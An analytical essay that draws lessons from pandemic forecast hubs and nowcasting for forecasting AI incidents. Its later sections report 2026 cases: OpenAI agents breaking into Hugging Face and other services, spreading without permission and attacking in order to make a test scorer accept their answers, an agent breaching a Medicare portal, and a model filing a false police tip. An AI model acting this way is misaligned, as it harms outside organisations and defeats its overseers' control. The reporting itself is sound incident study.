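# Real-time forecasting for a fast-moving AI incident: what pandemic forecast hubs teach

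## Pandemic forecast hubs and the question they raise for AI

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, combines them, publishes them and scores them against what later happened. Universities and public health agencies ran several hubs during the COVID-19 pandemic. The largest, in the United States, gathered more than 92 million individual predictions in its first two years. The hubs stored each forecast with its date, so researchers could later compare it with what occurred.

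An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. If one unfolded over hours or weeks, officials would want roughly what health officials wanted in 2020, which was an estimate of how bad things were and how bad they would soon be. Researchers have measured how well the pandemic hubs did, but for now they can only argue by analogy about whether a similar system would work for an AI incident.

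### One week at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, set up the US hub with the Reich Lab, a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub worked. Every forecast had a target and a horizon. The target was a defined quantity or event, such as the number of deaths reported in Ohio in a given week. The horizon was how far ahead the forecast looked.

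If a team submitted a death forecast between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, its "one week ahead" forecast covered the deaths added to the official total between Saturday 10 October and Saturday 17 October. To enter the hub's combined forecast, the team had to send 23 quantiles for each place and horizon. A quantile pairs a value with a probability. For example, a team that put 900 at the 0.9 level gave a 90% chance that the count would be 900 or lower. The levels ran from 0.01 to 0.99, mostly in steps of 0.05, with extra levels near both ends. The 0.5 level is the median. The others pair off into prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, so the values at 0.025 and 0.975 bound the 95% interval. For cases, which teams could forecast for each of more than 3,000 counties, the hub asked for only seven quantiles.

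The team uploaded its file to a public repository, where software checked the format and rejected files submitted more than two days after their creation date. That rule kept out forecasts made with hindsight. The hub did not reject teams for lacking credentials or submitting odd numbers. The combined forecast had somewhat stricter requirements. According to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's notes on its methods, a model also had to cover every horizon in the combined forecast, and the staff left out any model that predicted more deaths than a place had inhabitants.

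Submissions closed on Monday. On Tuesday morning the hub's staff combined the teams' forecasts into a single one, called the ensemble. By October 2020 they did this by taking the median across models at each quantile level. If three teams put their 0.9 quantile at 500, 620 and 1,400 deaths, the ensemble's 0.9 quantile was 620, so the outlying team had little influence. CDC staff then reviewed the result and updated the agency's public forecasting page on Thursday morning, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's account of its weekly cycle. On that schedule, a forecast for the week of 11 to 17 October reached the public after four of the seven days had passed.

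The CDC page showed where the teams disagreed as well as their combined forecast. Its chart for deaths in California, which appears in the International Institute of Forecasters' *Comparing ensemble approaches* (2020), had the individual teams' forecasts in one panel and the ensemble, with its 50% and 95% intervals, in another. In April 2026, the CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* page gave a forecast of about 1,600 new hospital admissions for the week ending 18 April, with a 95% prediction interval of 910 to 3,000.

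Scoring came later, once there was a ground truth, the agreed data for judging a forecast. For cases and deaths the hub used counts from Johns Hopkins University, which compiled the reports of state and local health departments. Those reports came with a reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data, and some of the later revisions were large. The staff then applied two main measures:

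- Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals. Well-judged 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes.
- The weighted interval score (WIS) is a penalty that rises with a forecast's width and with its distance from the outcome, so lower is better.

They also compared each model with a baseline, a simple forecast that a model must beat to be useful. The hub's baseline used the latest observed value as its central prediction and based its spread on past week-to-week changes.

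### From an influenza contest to the COVID-19 hubs

The US hub grew out of influenza forecasting. In 2013 the CDC announced a contest to predict the coming flu season, and Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) report that nine teams submitted 13 forecasts of its start, peak and intensity. The contest became a regular programme, FluSight, which the CDC has run every season since except 2020–21, when there was little influenza to forecast, according to its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. In 2017 the agency made flu forecasting part of its normal operations. Two years later it named national centres of excellence for the work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and at Carnegie Mellon University, as Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, in *Epidemic Tracking and Forecasting*, recount. (The two led the Carnegie Mellon group.)

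When the Reich Lab launched the COVID-19 hub in early April 2020, it already had years of practice and a working relationship with the CDC. The first ensemble followed on 13 April. Unlike FluSight, the new hub forecast an unfamiliar disease, during an emergency with no predictable end. Fewer than ten models took part in the early weeks, and for the first month staff downloaded forecasts from teams' websites and reformatted them. Although the system had seven years of preparation behind it, there was no ensemble for hospital admissions, one of the quantities hospitals most needed, until December 2020, because standardised hospital data became available only in November.

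Australia chose a closed arrangement, quite unlike the American one. From July 2020, a small consortium under government contract produced weekly ensemble forecasts of daily cases for each state and territory. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) describes how three or four teams shared their results on a private discussion board, criticised one another's models, and agreed each week which to include.

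The European hub opened in March 2021 and returned to the open American design, but covered 32 countries. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, the EU's disease agency, funded it. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) counts 48 models over the hub's first year. A smaller hub for Germany and Poland had been running since autumn 2020.

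Open entry brought in far more models but made their performance harder to explain. Moss and colleagues note that both large hubs reported difficulty working out why some forecasts did better than others, because teams came and went and often described their methods only briefly. The Australians knew each model well enough to explain to officials why a forecast looked the way it did. Their arrangement also let them work with case records under strict data protection rules, which may matter for AI, where much of the relevant data would be confidential.

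The original US hub stopped taking submissions on 1 May 2024. The CDC still publishes COVID-19 ensemble forecasts on a 2025 page, which it last updated in October 2026.

### Forecasts, scenario projections and nowcasts

The hubs used "forecast" to mean a probability statement about what will happen, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. People often use the word more loosely, for any number that comes out of a model. In the Australian state of Victoria, the government had tied the easing of its 2020 lockdown to the average number of new cases over 14 days. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* (Moss, Price and colleagues, 2023) reports that the forecast of 26 August gave a 63.5% chance that this average would be at or below 50 by 13 September. The average first reached that level on that day. Scoring probabilities takes many forecasts, because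 one outcome is little evidence of whether 63.5% was the right figure.

A scenario projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. Modellers might project, for example, what would follow if a government eased restrictions at different levels of vaccine coverage. Australian governments drew on modelling of this type in 2021 when they set vaccination targets for reopening the country. A projection can be scored only if its assumptions turn out to hold, and Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) note in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that scenarios typically remain counterfactual. In the United States, a separate Scenario Modeling Hub collected scenario projections.

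The line between conditional and unconditional forecasts can blur in practice. The US hub asked for "unconditional" forecasts, which were supposed to allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models nevertheless rested on some assumption about what governments and the public would do. A team could therefore model the disease correctly and still miss because a governor's policy differed from what it had assumed.

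A nowcast estimates the present situation from reports that are still incomplete. During Victoria's outbreak, the latest daily counts were always too low because some people who already had symptoms were not yet in the data. The Australian modellers estimated how many were missing, corrected the recent counts and started their forecasts from those.

### What a fast-moving AI incident would be

An AI incident is fast-moving if it changes faster than normal reporting and decision-making can keep up with. One example would be AI agents breaking into one computer system after another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but that incident did not show that such intrusions could spread widely. A wider spread would resemble an epidemic fairly closely, because the affected organisations could be counted, their number could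 grow, and each breach may lead to others.

In another kind of incident, a dangerous model runs outside its developer's control, or someone obtains its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US government's readiness for both possibilities, and for a third scenario in which users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommends a federal AI emergency unit whose duties would include forecasting, but it has in mind forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive rather than of how an emergency already under way will develop.

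The third kind is the failure of a widely used AI service. If many hospitals, banks or software companies rely on the same model, an outage or a faulty update could affect all of them at once. The failure would not have to spread from one victim to the next, so a contagion model would be the wrong tool. It would be more useful to forecast how long the failure will last and which other services will stop working as a result.

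### How an AI incident differs from an epidemic

Influenza forecasters had decades of past seasons to draw on, but Rosenfeld and Tibshirani write that relevant historical data for pandemics are "almost nonexistent". COVID-19 forecasters managed partly because the pandemic soon supplied new data every week from dozens of places. An AI incident might be over before it had produced a comparable series. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani also argue that forecasting has only a limited role while an outbreak is still local, because its basic dynamics are unclear and single events can have large consequences. That description would fit many AI incidents from beginning to end, which is perhaps the most serious reason to doubt that the method would work for AI.

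An AI incident may involve an adversary that reacts to forecasts. An epidemic forecast can alter the outcome by changing people's behaviour, but the virus does not respond to the forecast itself. In an AI incident, a human attacker or an AI agent with internet access could read a public forecast and change plans. Either might also hide evidence or plant false evidence, which would corrupt the data as well as the prediction. This concern applies to intrusions and stolen models but has little bearing on accidental outages.

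The main pandemic counts came from public health departments, and the US government could order hospitals to report. Even so, nearly universal compliance took until December 2020, according to Rosenfeld and Tibshirani. In an AI incident, the most informative records would probably be the logs of the developer, the cloud provider and the victims, who may have legal or commercial reasons to disclose little. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with AI company employees, and auditors stationed inside the companies, to close such gaps in what the government can detect.

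An AI incident may grow far faster than an epidemic. Victoria went from about six cases a day in May 2020 to more than 60 by late June, which implies that cases doubled roughly every eight days. The US hub's forecasts were due on Monday evening, and the CDC published its update on Thursday morning, about 60 hours later. An outbreak growing at Victoria's rate would increase by around a quarter in that time, so the published forecast would be a little out of date but still usable. If the number of compromised systems instead doubled every six hours, a purely illustrative figure, it would grow about a thousandfold over the same 60 hours. A hub for that kind of incident would have to collect, combine and publish forecasts within an hour or two, and much of the checking that people did between Monday and Thursday would have to happen in advance or by machine.

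## Estimating the present when reports arrive late

A forecast must start from an estimate of the present, and in most outbreaks, as in Victoria's, the newest figures are the least complete. Someone who falls ill on Monday may wait two days for a test and another two for the result, and the health department may need several more days to enter the case in its database. A chart of cases by the date symptoms began therefore tends to show a fall over the last few days even while the outbreak is growing. The counts for those days rise in later versions of the chart as the missing reports come in.

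In the winter of 2021–22, Germany's first published figure for COVID-19 hospitalisations on a given date included only 50–60% of those the authorities eventually counted for that date. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 85% had been counted after two weeks. The figure still rose by more than 3% after day 70.

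Most health agencies either publish the incomplete figures as they are or leave the most recent days off the chart (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*). Incomplete figures can make a growing outbreak appear to shrink, and a shortened chart discards the newest information, but a nowcast avoids both problems.

### The basic nowcast

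The simplest method is a single division:

estimated total = reports received so far ÷ fraction normally received by this stage

If 120 reports have arrived for Monday, and 40% of a day's reports have normally arrived by this stage, the estimated total is 120 ÷ 0.40 = 300. By 26 September 2020, New York City had received reports of 456 cases diagnosed on 21 September. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* estimated that 87.0% of that day's cases had been reported, which gives an estimated total of 524.

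Analysts estimate the fraction from past reports. They draw up a table with a row for each date and a column for each length of delay. Each cell holds the number of reports for that date that arrived after that many days. They call the table a reporting triangle because the latest dates still have empty cells. From the older, complete rows, they calculate what share of reports usually arrives on the first day, the second day and so on, and they assume that recent dates will follow the same pattern. To put a range around the estimate, Johnson and colleagues repeat the calculation for past dates, using only the reports that had arrived at the time, and measure how far off each estimate would have been.

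Correcting for late reports depends on someone having kept the old, incomplete figures. The US National Center for Health Statistics withholds some of its data on deaths until it has at least 20% of the deaths it expects from a jurisdiction, which can take several weeks. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani argue that forecasters can make good use of much rougher numbers if they have enough past provisional figures to compare with the final ones. The first fast-moving AI incident would probably have no such history. Forecasters would have to estimate the fraction of reports that had already arrived from something similar, perhaps ordinary cyberattacks, and would have little idea how well that estimate fitted.

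### When the delays themselves change

Suppose laboratories have fallen behind, so that the 120 reports for Monday are only 30% of the total instead of the usual 40%. The true number is 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400. The nowcast still gives 300, which is 25% too low. This error tends to occur when accurate estimates are most needed, because a surge in cases makes laboratories fall behind.

Something like this happened in Victoria in July 2020. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* describes Australia's first nowcasts, which assumed a constant reporting delay. By Victoria's second wave, the modellers allowed the delay to vary, but they still had to estimate it from earlier batches of data. The data available on 8 July showed cases falling between 25 and 30 June, even after correction for the delay. The forecast made that day was unusually confident. Its 50% interval was narrow, sloped downwards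 and lay below every daily count that followed, including those for days that had already passed when the forecast was made. Moss and colleagues note that the forecast might have suggested a chance to eliminate the virus from the state. Daily cases instead rose to about 450 by the end of the month.

Later data showed many more cases for those last days of June. The modellers could not trace the missing reports to a particular cluster, but they think it plausible that record case numbers had strained testing, contact tracing and reporting. By late July they had recognised that delays were much longer and their corrections were too small, according to Moss and colleagues' later evaluation.

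Correcting the data was still better than ignoring the recent days. Moss and colleagues compared forecasts that used every day with an estimated 50% or more of its cases reported with forecasts that used only days at least 95% complete. The forecasts that included the less complete days scored better on average, although they did slightly worse on days with one to nine cases. On 5 August, the raw counts appeared to show Victoria's epidemic declining. The corrected forecast did not predict a decline, and cases stayed near their peak for another two weeks.

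No formula can detect a new reporting bottleneck immediately, so the Australian team stressed regular contact with the people who managed the data. In an AI incident, the equivalent would be a call from the affected company saying its engineers were a day behind in reading the logs.

### A scored comparison in Germany

The German study compared eight methods for nowcasting the weekly count of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in real time. From November 2021, German governments tied restrictions to this count, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. The count assigned each patient to the date a health office registered their positive test, so a week's count kept rising as people who had tested positive that week went into hospital. But officials applied the thresholds to the first published value. That value was more than 75% complete in Bremen and less than 50% complete in Saxony,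 so the same figure could correspond to a much higher final count in Saxony.

Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the models estimated the final count for that day and for each of the previous 28 days. The estimates covered the whole country and, with a few gaps, each of the 16 states and separate age groups. The organisers registered their scoring plan in advance and used the data available on 8 August 2022 as the ground truth. The baseline was the uncorrected figure.

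Most of the models had an average weighted interval score roughly 80% lower than the baseline's. The best model, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, scored about 90% lower. The baseline was easy to beat, since everyone involved knew the first figures were badly incomplete, but officials were using it. For the most recent week, which matters most to decision-makers, a plain average of the eight models did best.

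The models were much worse at estimating uncertainty. Nearly all produced prediction intervals that were too narrow, partly because most teams had assumed that no more reports would arrive after about 40 days. Two teams, from Ilmenau and Karlsruhe, based the width of their intervals on the size of their own past errors, and their intervals were the most reliable. After the study, a Munich team tried the same approach and improved its scores, but its intervals were still too narrow.

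Every method relied on something staying constant, and Wolffram and colleagues describe the errors that followed when it changed. In mid-November 2021 Saxony's overloaded hospitals fell behind with their reports, and most models underestimated the count, much as in Victoria. The organisers posted a warning about the problem on their website. Authorities in Bremen deleted a batch of apparently mistaken entries in January 2022, which left the earlier nowcasts too high. The Ilmenau model, which also used the number of positive tests, assumed that a fixed share of people who tested positive would go to hospital. It overshot when the milder Omicron variant arrived and that share fell.

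More elaborate models do not always give better estimates. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a hub that estimated what share of infections each variant caused in each state. From October 2024 to June 2025, a simple baseline that pooled national data did about as well as most of the five individual models, or slightly better. Models built for a single location did better than those that covered every state, possibly because their teams had more local data and got it sooner.

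### What a delay costs when numbers are growing

The harm that a delay does depends on how fast the situation is changing. Let T be the doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, and let D be the age of the last reliable count. The quantity has doubled D/T times since that count, so

current level = last reliable count × 2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of three days and a delay of seven, the multiplier is 2^(7/3), or about 5. If the last reliable count was 100 cases a day, the current figure is around 500. A chart that leaves off the latest week would therefore end at about a fifth of the current figure, a much larger error than the 25% in the earlier example.

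Delays of this length are still normal. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) includes the New Zealand report of 1 August 2025, which used COVID-19 data up to 27 July but data on influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus, only up to 19 July. An outbreak that doubled every eight days, as Victoria's did in June 2020, would grow by about half in the five days before the report and would triple in the 13 days before it.

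For AI, the numbers can only be illustrative. Suppose the number of compromised computer systems doubles every 12 hours. If the last reliable count is six hours old, the current number is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times that count, so the count is still a reasonable guide. If the count is seven days old, the number has doubled 14 times and is now 16,384 times as large. A count of 50 systems would have grown to more than 800,000.

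That last figure is not credible, because the formula assumes that growth never slows. In practice, an attack runs out of vulnerable systems, and defenders patch software, cancel stolen passwords and disconnect machines. If only 20,000 systems were vulnerable, unchecked doubling from 50 would reach all of them in a little over four days. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were 14 hours instead of 12, the multiplier after a week would be 4,096, a quarter as large. A week-old count would therefore be almost useless for estimating the present, even with a better model. Cutting the delay to a few hours would improve the estimate far more than changing the model would.

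### Signals from outside the official reports

Another way to deal with late reports is to use data that arrive by a different route. From April 2020, the Carnegie Mellon group led by Rosenfeld and Tibshirani ran COVIDcast, a public database of more than 170 measures of the epidemic and of people's behaviour. They included medical insurance claims, Google searches for loss of smell or taste, and a survey that reached people through Facebook and drew about 50,000 responses a day. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes how the database stored every version of every number with its date of issue, so researchers could later see which numbers had been available on a given day.

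The survey proved useful in San Antonio, Texas. On 16 July 2020 the city reported a backlog of 4,810 cases from the previous two weeks, which produced a large false spike in the official count. The survey, which asked people whether they knew anyone nearby who was ill, showed no such jump, even though it received only about 350 responses a day from the surrounding county.

Insurance claims also arrived late, since doctors can take weeks to file them. The first estimates were typically more than 10% away from the final values, and took about 30 days to come within 5%. But the revisions followed a fairly regular pattern, so a nowcast could correct for them. Official counts of cases and deaths changed less predictably, often when an audit or a backlog added thousands at once.

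In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested whether such signals improve forecasts. They took a simple model that predicted cases from recent cases and added five COVIDcast signals to it, one at a time. They tested these models on 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020, forecasting one to three weeks ahead. The signals generally helped, but the gains were modest and came mostly when cases were flat or falling. The gains vanished when the researchers replaced the signals with random noise, so the signals contained real information.

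Only the Google searches improved the forecasts on average while cases were rising, which is when officials most need warning. But Google published the search data at least a week late during 2020, and the test used them as if they had been available immediately. The claims arrived three to five days late and the survey two days late, compared with one day for the official case counts. The extra signals were less prone to certain errors than the official data, but they were not faster. The study also found that testing a model on final data, instead of the data available at the time, could make it look up to 10% better than it was.

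Case counts were a weak early warning for hospitals. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that in California and Massachusetts they ran only slightly ahead of hospital admissions, and that adding them to a model did not consistently improve it.

Rosenfeld and Tibshirani place more hope in hospitals' electronic records. They propose that each hospital system answer the same set of queries every day and send back only totals, so that individual patient records stay within the system. If a new symptom emerged, officials could add a query for it overnight. AI developers and cloud providers might be more willing to answer queries about their logs in this way than to hand the logs over, though nobody has shown that they would be.

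### The Australian forecast of June 2022

The clearest success for an outside signal came from genetic data. On 11 June 2022 the Australian consortium reported forecasts based on cases up to 31 May. Cases were falling, and the forecasts showed them continuing to fall in every state and territory. On 16 June the modellers received additional genomic data from New South Wales, which they used to estimate how much faster a new variant, Omicron BA.5, was spreading than the older ones. They added this estimate to their models, and the next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, although case counts had not yet begun to rise. Cases began to increase later that month and peaked in July. Moss and colleagues say that the forecasts helped convince health officials that the decline would not last.

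A falling total can hide a coming rise. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases a week, 900 come from an old variant that shrinks by 20% a week and 100 from a new one that grows by 50% a week. The total falls to about 800 after two weeks, is about the same after three, and passes 1,000 after five. The total alone gives a model no basis for predicting the rise, but a model that includes the two growth rates can predict it from the start.

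This was a single episode, reported by the people who made the forecast, but it suggests that a slow signal can still be useful. Genetic sequencing is slow, and the US variant hub rarely had any sequences from the latest week or two. But a variant's advantage changes much less from day to day than the number of cases does, so a somewhat old estimate can still be right. In an AI incident, a new attack method might likewise account for only a few intrusions while spreading faster than the rest. Investigators who examined a sample of intrusions closely could notice it before it showed up in the total.

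## What outsiders know, and when, during an AI incident

A nowcast corrects for late reports, so it can't work until some reports have arrived. In several AI incidents of 2026 there were none, because the developer did not yet know what its own models had done. Two public agencies did not learn for almost twelve weeks that an AI agent had interfered with their websites.

The intrusion into Hugging Face has the fullest public record. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Both companies later published dated accounts, so readers can compare what each knew on a given day with what the public knew.

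### The Hugging Face intrusion day by day

The agents compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on Thursday 16 July, five days after it began.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was fairly precise about the damage. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that the company's services use. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It had used an AI model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

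But Hugging Face could not say whose agents they were. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions, but neither was right. It was also still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data. Clement Delangue, a co-founder, later said the company had suspected one of the leading AI developers because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The company left that suspicion out of its notice, so outside forecasters could not have used it.

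On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another online service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

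That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to "an AI agent framework". OpenAI (2026) announced on Tuesday 21 July that its own models were responsible, ten days after the intrusion began and eight days after it ended.

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents had done, and OpenAI's records could have identified the agents, but for a week nobody compared the two. Once staff compared credentials, they found strong evidence of a match that same day. This is only one case, but it suggests that a forecasting system for AI incidents would need data from developers and victims at the same time.

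Outsiders also could not tell whether the danger had passed. A forecaster reading the notice of 16 July might reasonably have concluded that it had, since Hugging Face had removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. But agents inside OpenAI were still extending their access to the company's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI describes this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it came from the same kind of testing and involved some of the same tools. The company did not report shutting down all work with that family of research models until 23 July, and it found one more copy running on 29 July.

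Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the June alert to a test and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software system and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI's technical report described the June alert 60 days after it happened.

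### What the later reports changed

By 21 July the public knew who had run the agents, but much of the rest was missing or wrong.

| Date | What the public learned | Days since 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face; operator unknown | 5 |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | 10 |
| 27 July | Detailed reconstruction, with a start date of 9 July | 16 |
| 28 July | The agents had also used accounts on four other services | 17 |
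| 26 August | Earlier alerts, number of agents, a different motive | 46 |

The incident's start date depends on which event one counts as the start. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction of 27 July put it at 9 July. OpenAI's August report begins on 8 July, when the agents first reached the public internet, and dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Counting from 8 July, the public waited 13 days to learn who was responsible.

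The revision of 28 July would have mattered most to anyone tracking the spread of the incident. Until then, the two companies had identified only one affected service, Hugging Face. In the revision, OpenAI said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests.

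Even this did not settle the count. Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said that the agents had accessed its systems, but on 29 July Hugging Face amended its account to say that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised. The agents had exploited an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers was running on Modal's platform. The number of affected services was therefore one or five, depending on whether a single user's account counted, and it was easy to mistake a breach of a customer's program for a breach of the company hosting it.

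The August reports changed the explanation of why the agents had attacked. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already produce answers to the test. The agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as genuine (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A forecaster who relied on the July explanation might have expected the agents to stop once they had the answers.

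The same review, which covered only 7 to 13 July, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's own report added that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody could have scored a forecast of any of these numbers in July.

Some early information held up well. Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 events and later reconstructed 17,600 actions. The first count came from the company's own logs, so it could be made without knowing who had sent the agents. The number of other services affected was harder to establish because OpenAI held much of the evidence.

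It is harder to tell when the government learned of the intrusion. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, but two weeks later Forlini could not establish when the FBI had found out, and the bureau declined to comment. Officials may have known more than the public during that time, or only what was in the notice.

### Two slower cases

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. When the affected organisation doesn't notice an incident, the first report has to come from the developer, which can take much longer.

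On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

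OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. An incident doubling every 12 hours, the illustrative rate used earlier, would have grown almost eightfold in that time. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The breach was public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported the government's announcement in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

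Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). It described the delay as two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's notice to the police.

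| Case | From event to developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the affected organisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

In the Medicare row, 54 days is an upper limit because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI may have found the breach earlier, in which case it waited more than 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

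Neither of the slow cases did much harm, which is probably partly why they took so long to surface. A failure that shut down a hospital would be obvious at once, even if its cause was not. The long delays are more relevant to incidents that leave few visible signs, such as the theft of credentials or data. The Philadelphia police had the tip from the first evening, but they had no reason to suspect that a machine had written it.

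### Who must report, and how fast

Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with Chinese policy.

- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, with other deadlines for other harms. The reports go to the EU's AI Office.
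- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. As enacted, the law gives them 15 days to report other critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents to the state. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

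All of these deadlines run from when the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the natural starting point is 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. A 24-hour limit would have expired on 21 July, a two-day limit on 22 July, a 72-hour limit on 23 July and a five-day limit on 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Even the strictest deadline would have made almost no difference, because nine of the ten days had passed before it began to run.

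Many of the rules may also not have applied. Nobody's life was at risk, so California's 24-hour limit would not have covered this incident. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident largely in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, which may exclude a break-in of this kind. The EU Code mainly concerns models that companies put on the market, so it may not have covered the model that did most of the damage, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

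A different reporting trigger would have helped more than a shorter deadline. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal system. A rule requiring OpenAI to report that within 72 hours would have made the report due on 8 July, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. An official who read it might still have done nothing. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time, and an outsider would have known less than they did.

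Such a rule could also produce many unimportant reports. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. After a second scan, the company was left with the four serious incidents it already knew about. Requiring a report for every suspicious record would make the few that matter hard to find, so the rule would need a rarer trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a system it was not supposed to enter.

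A deadline could have saved some time in the other two cases. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it did, which would have cut the total wait from 83 days to 57. The same rule would have moved the Philadelphia report from day 81 to day 75. Both calculations assume that the incident was serious enough to report, which is unlikely for a tip that ended up in a spam folder.

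They also assume the report would have reached the right people. The European and American rules require developers to inform authorities in Brussels, California or New York, and those authorities would have had to pass the news on to Canberra. The Medicare report took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, a delay inside the Australian government that no obligation on a developer would have removed. An emergency contact staffed at night would have saved the first day and a half.

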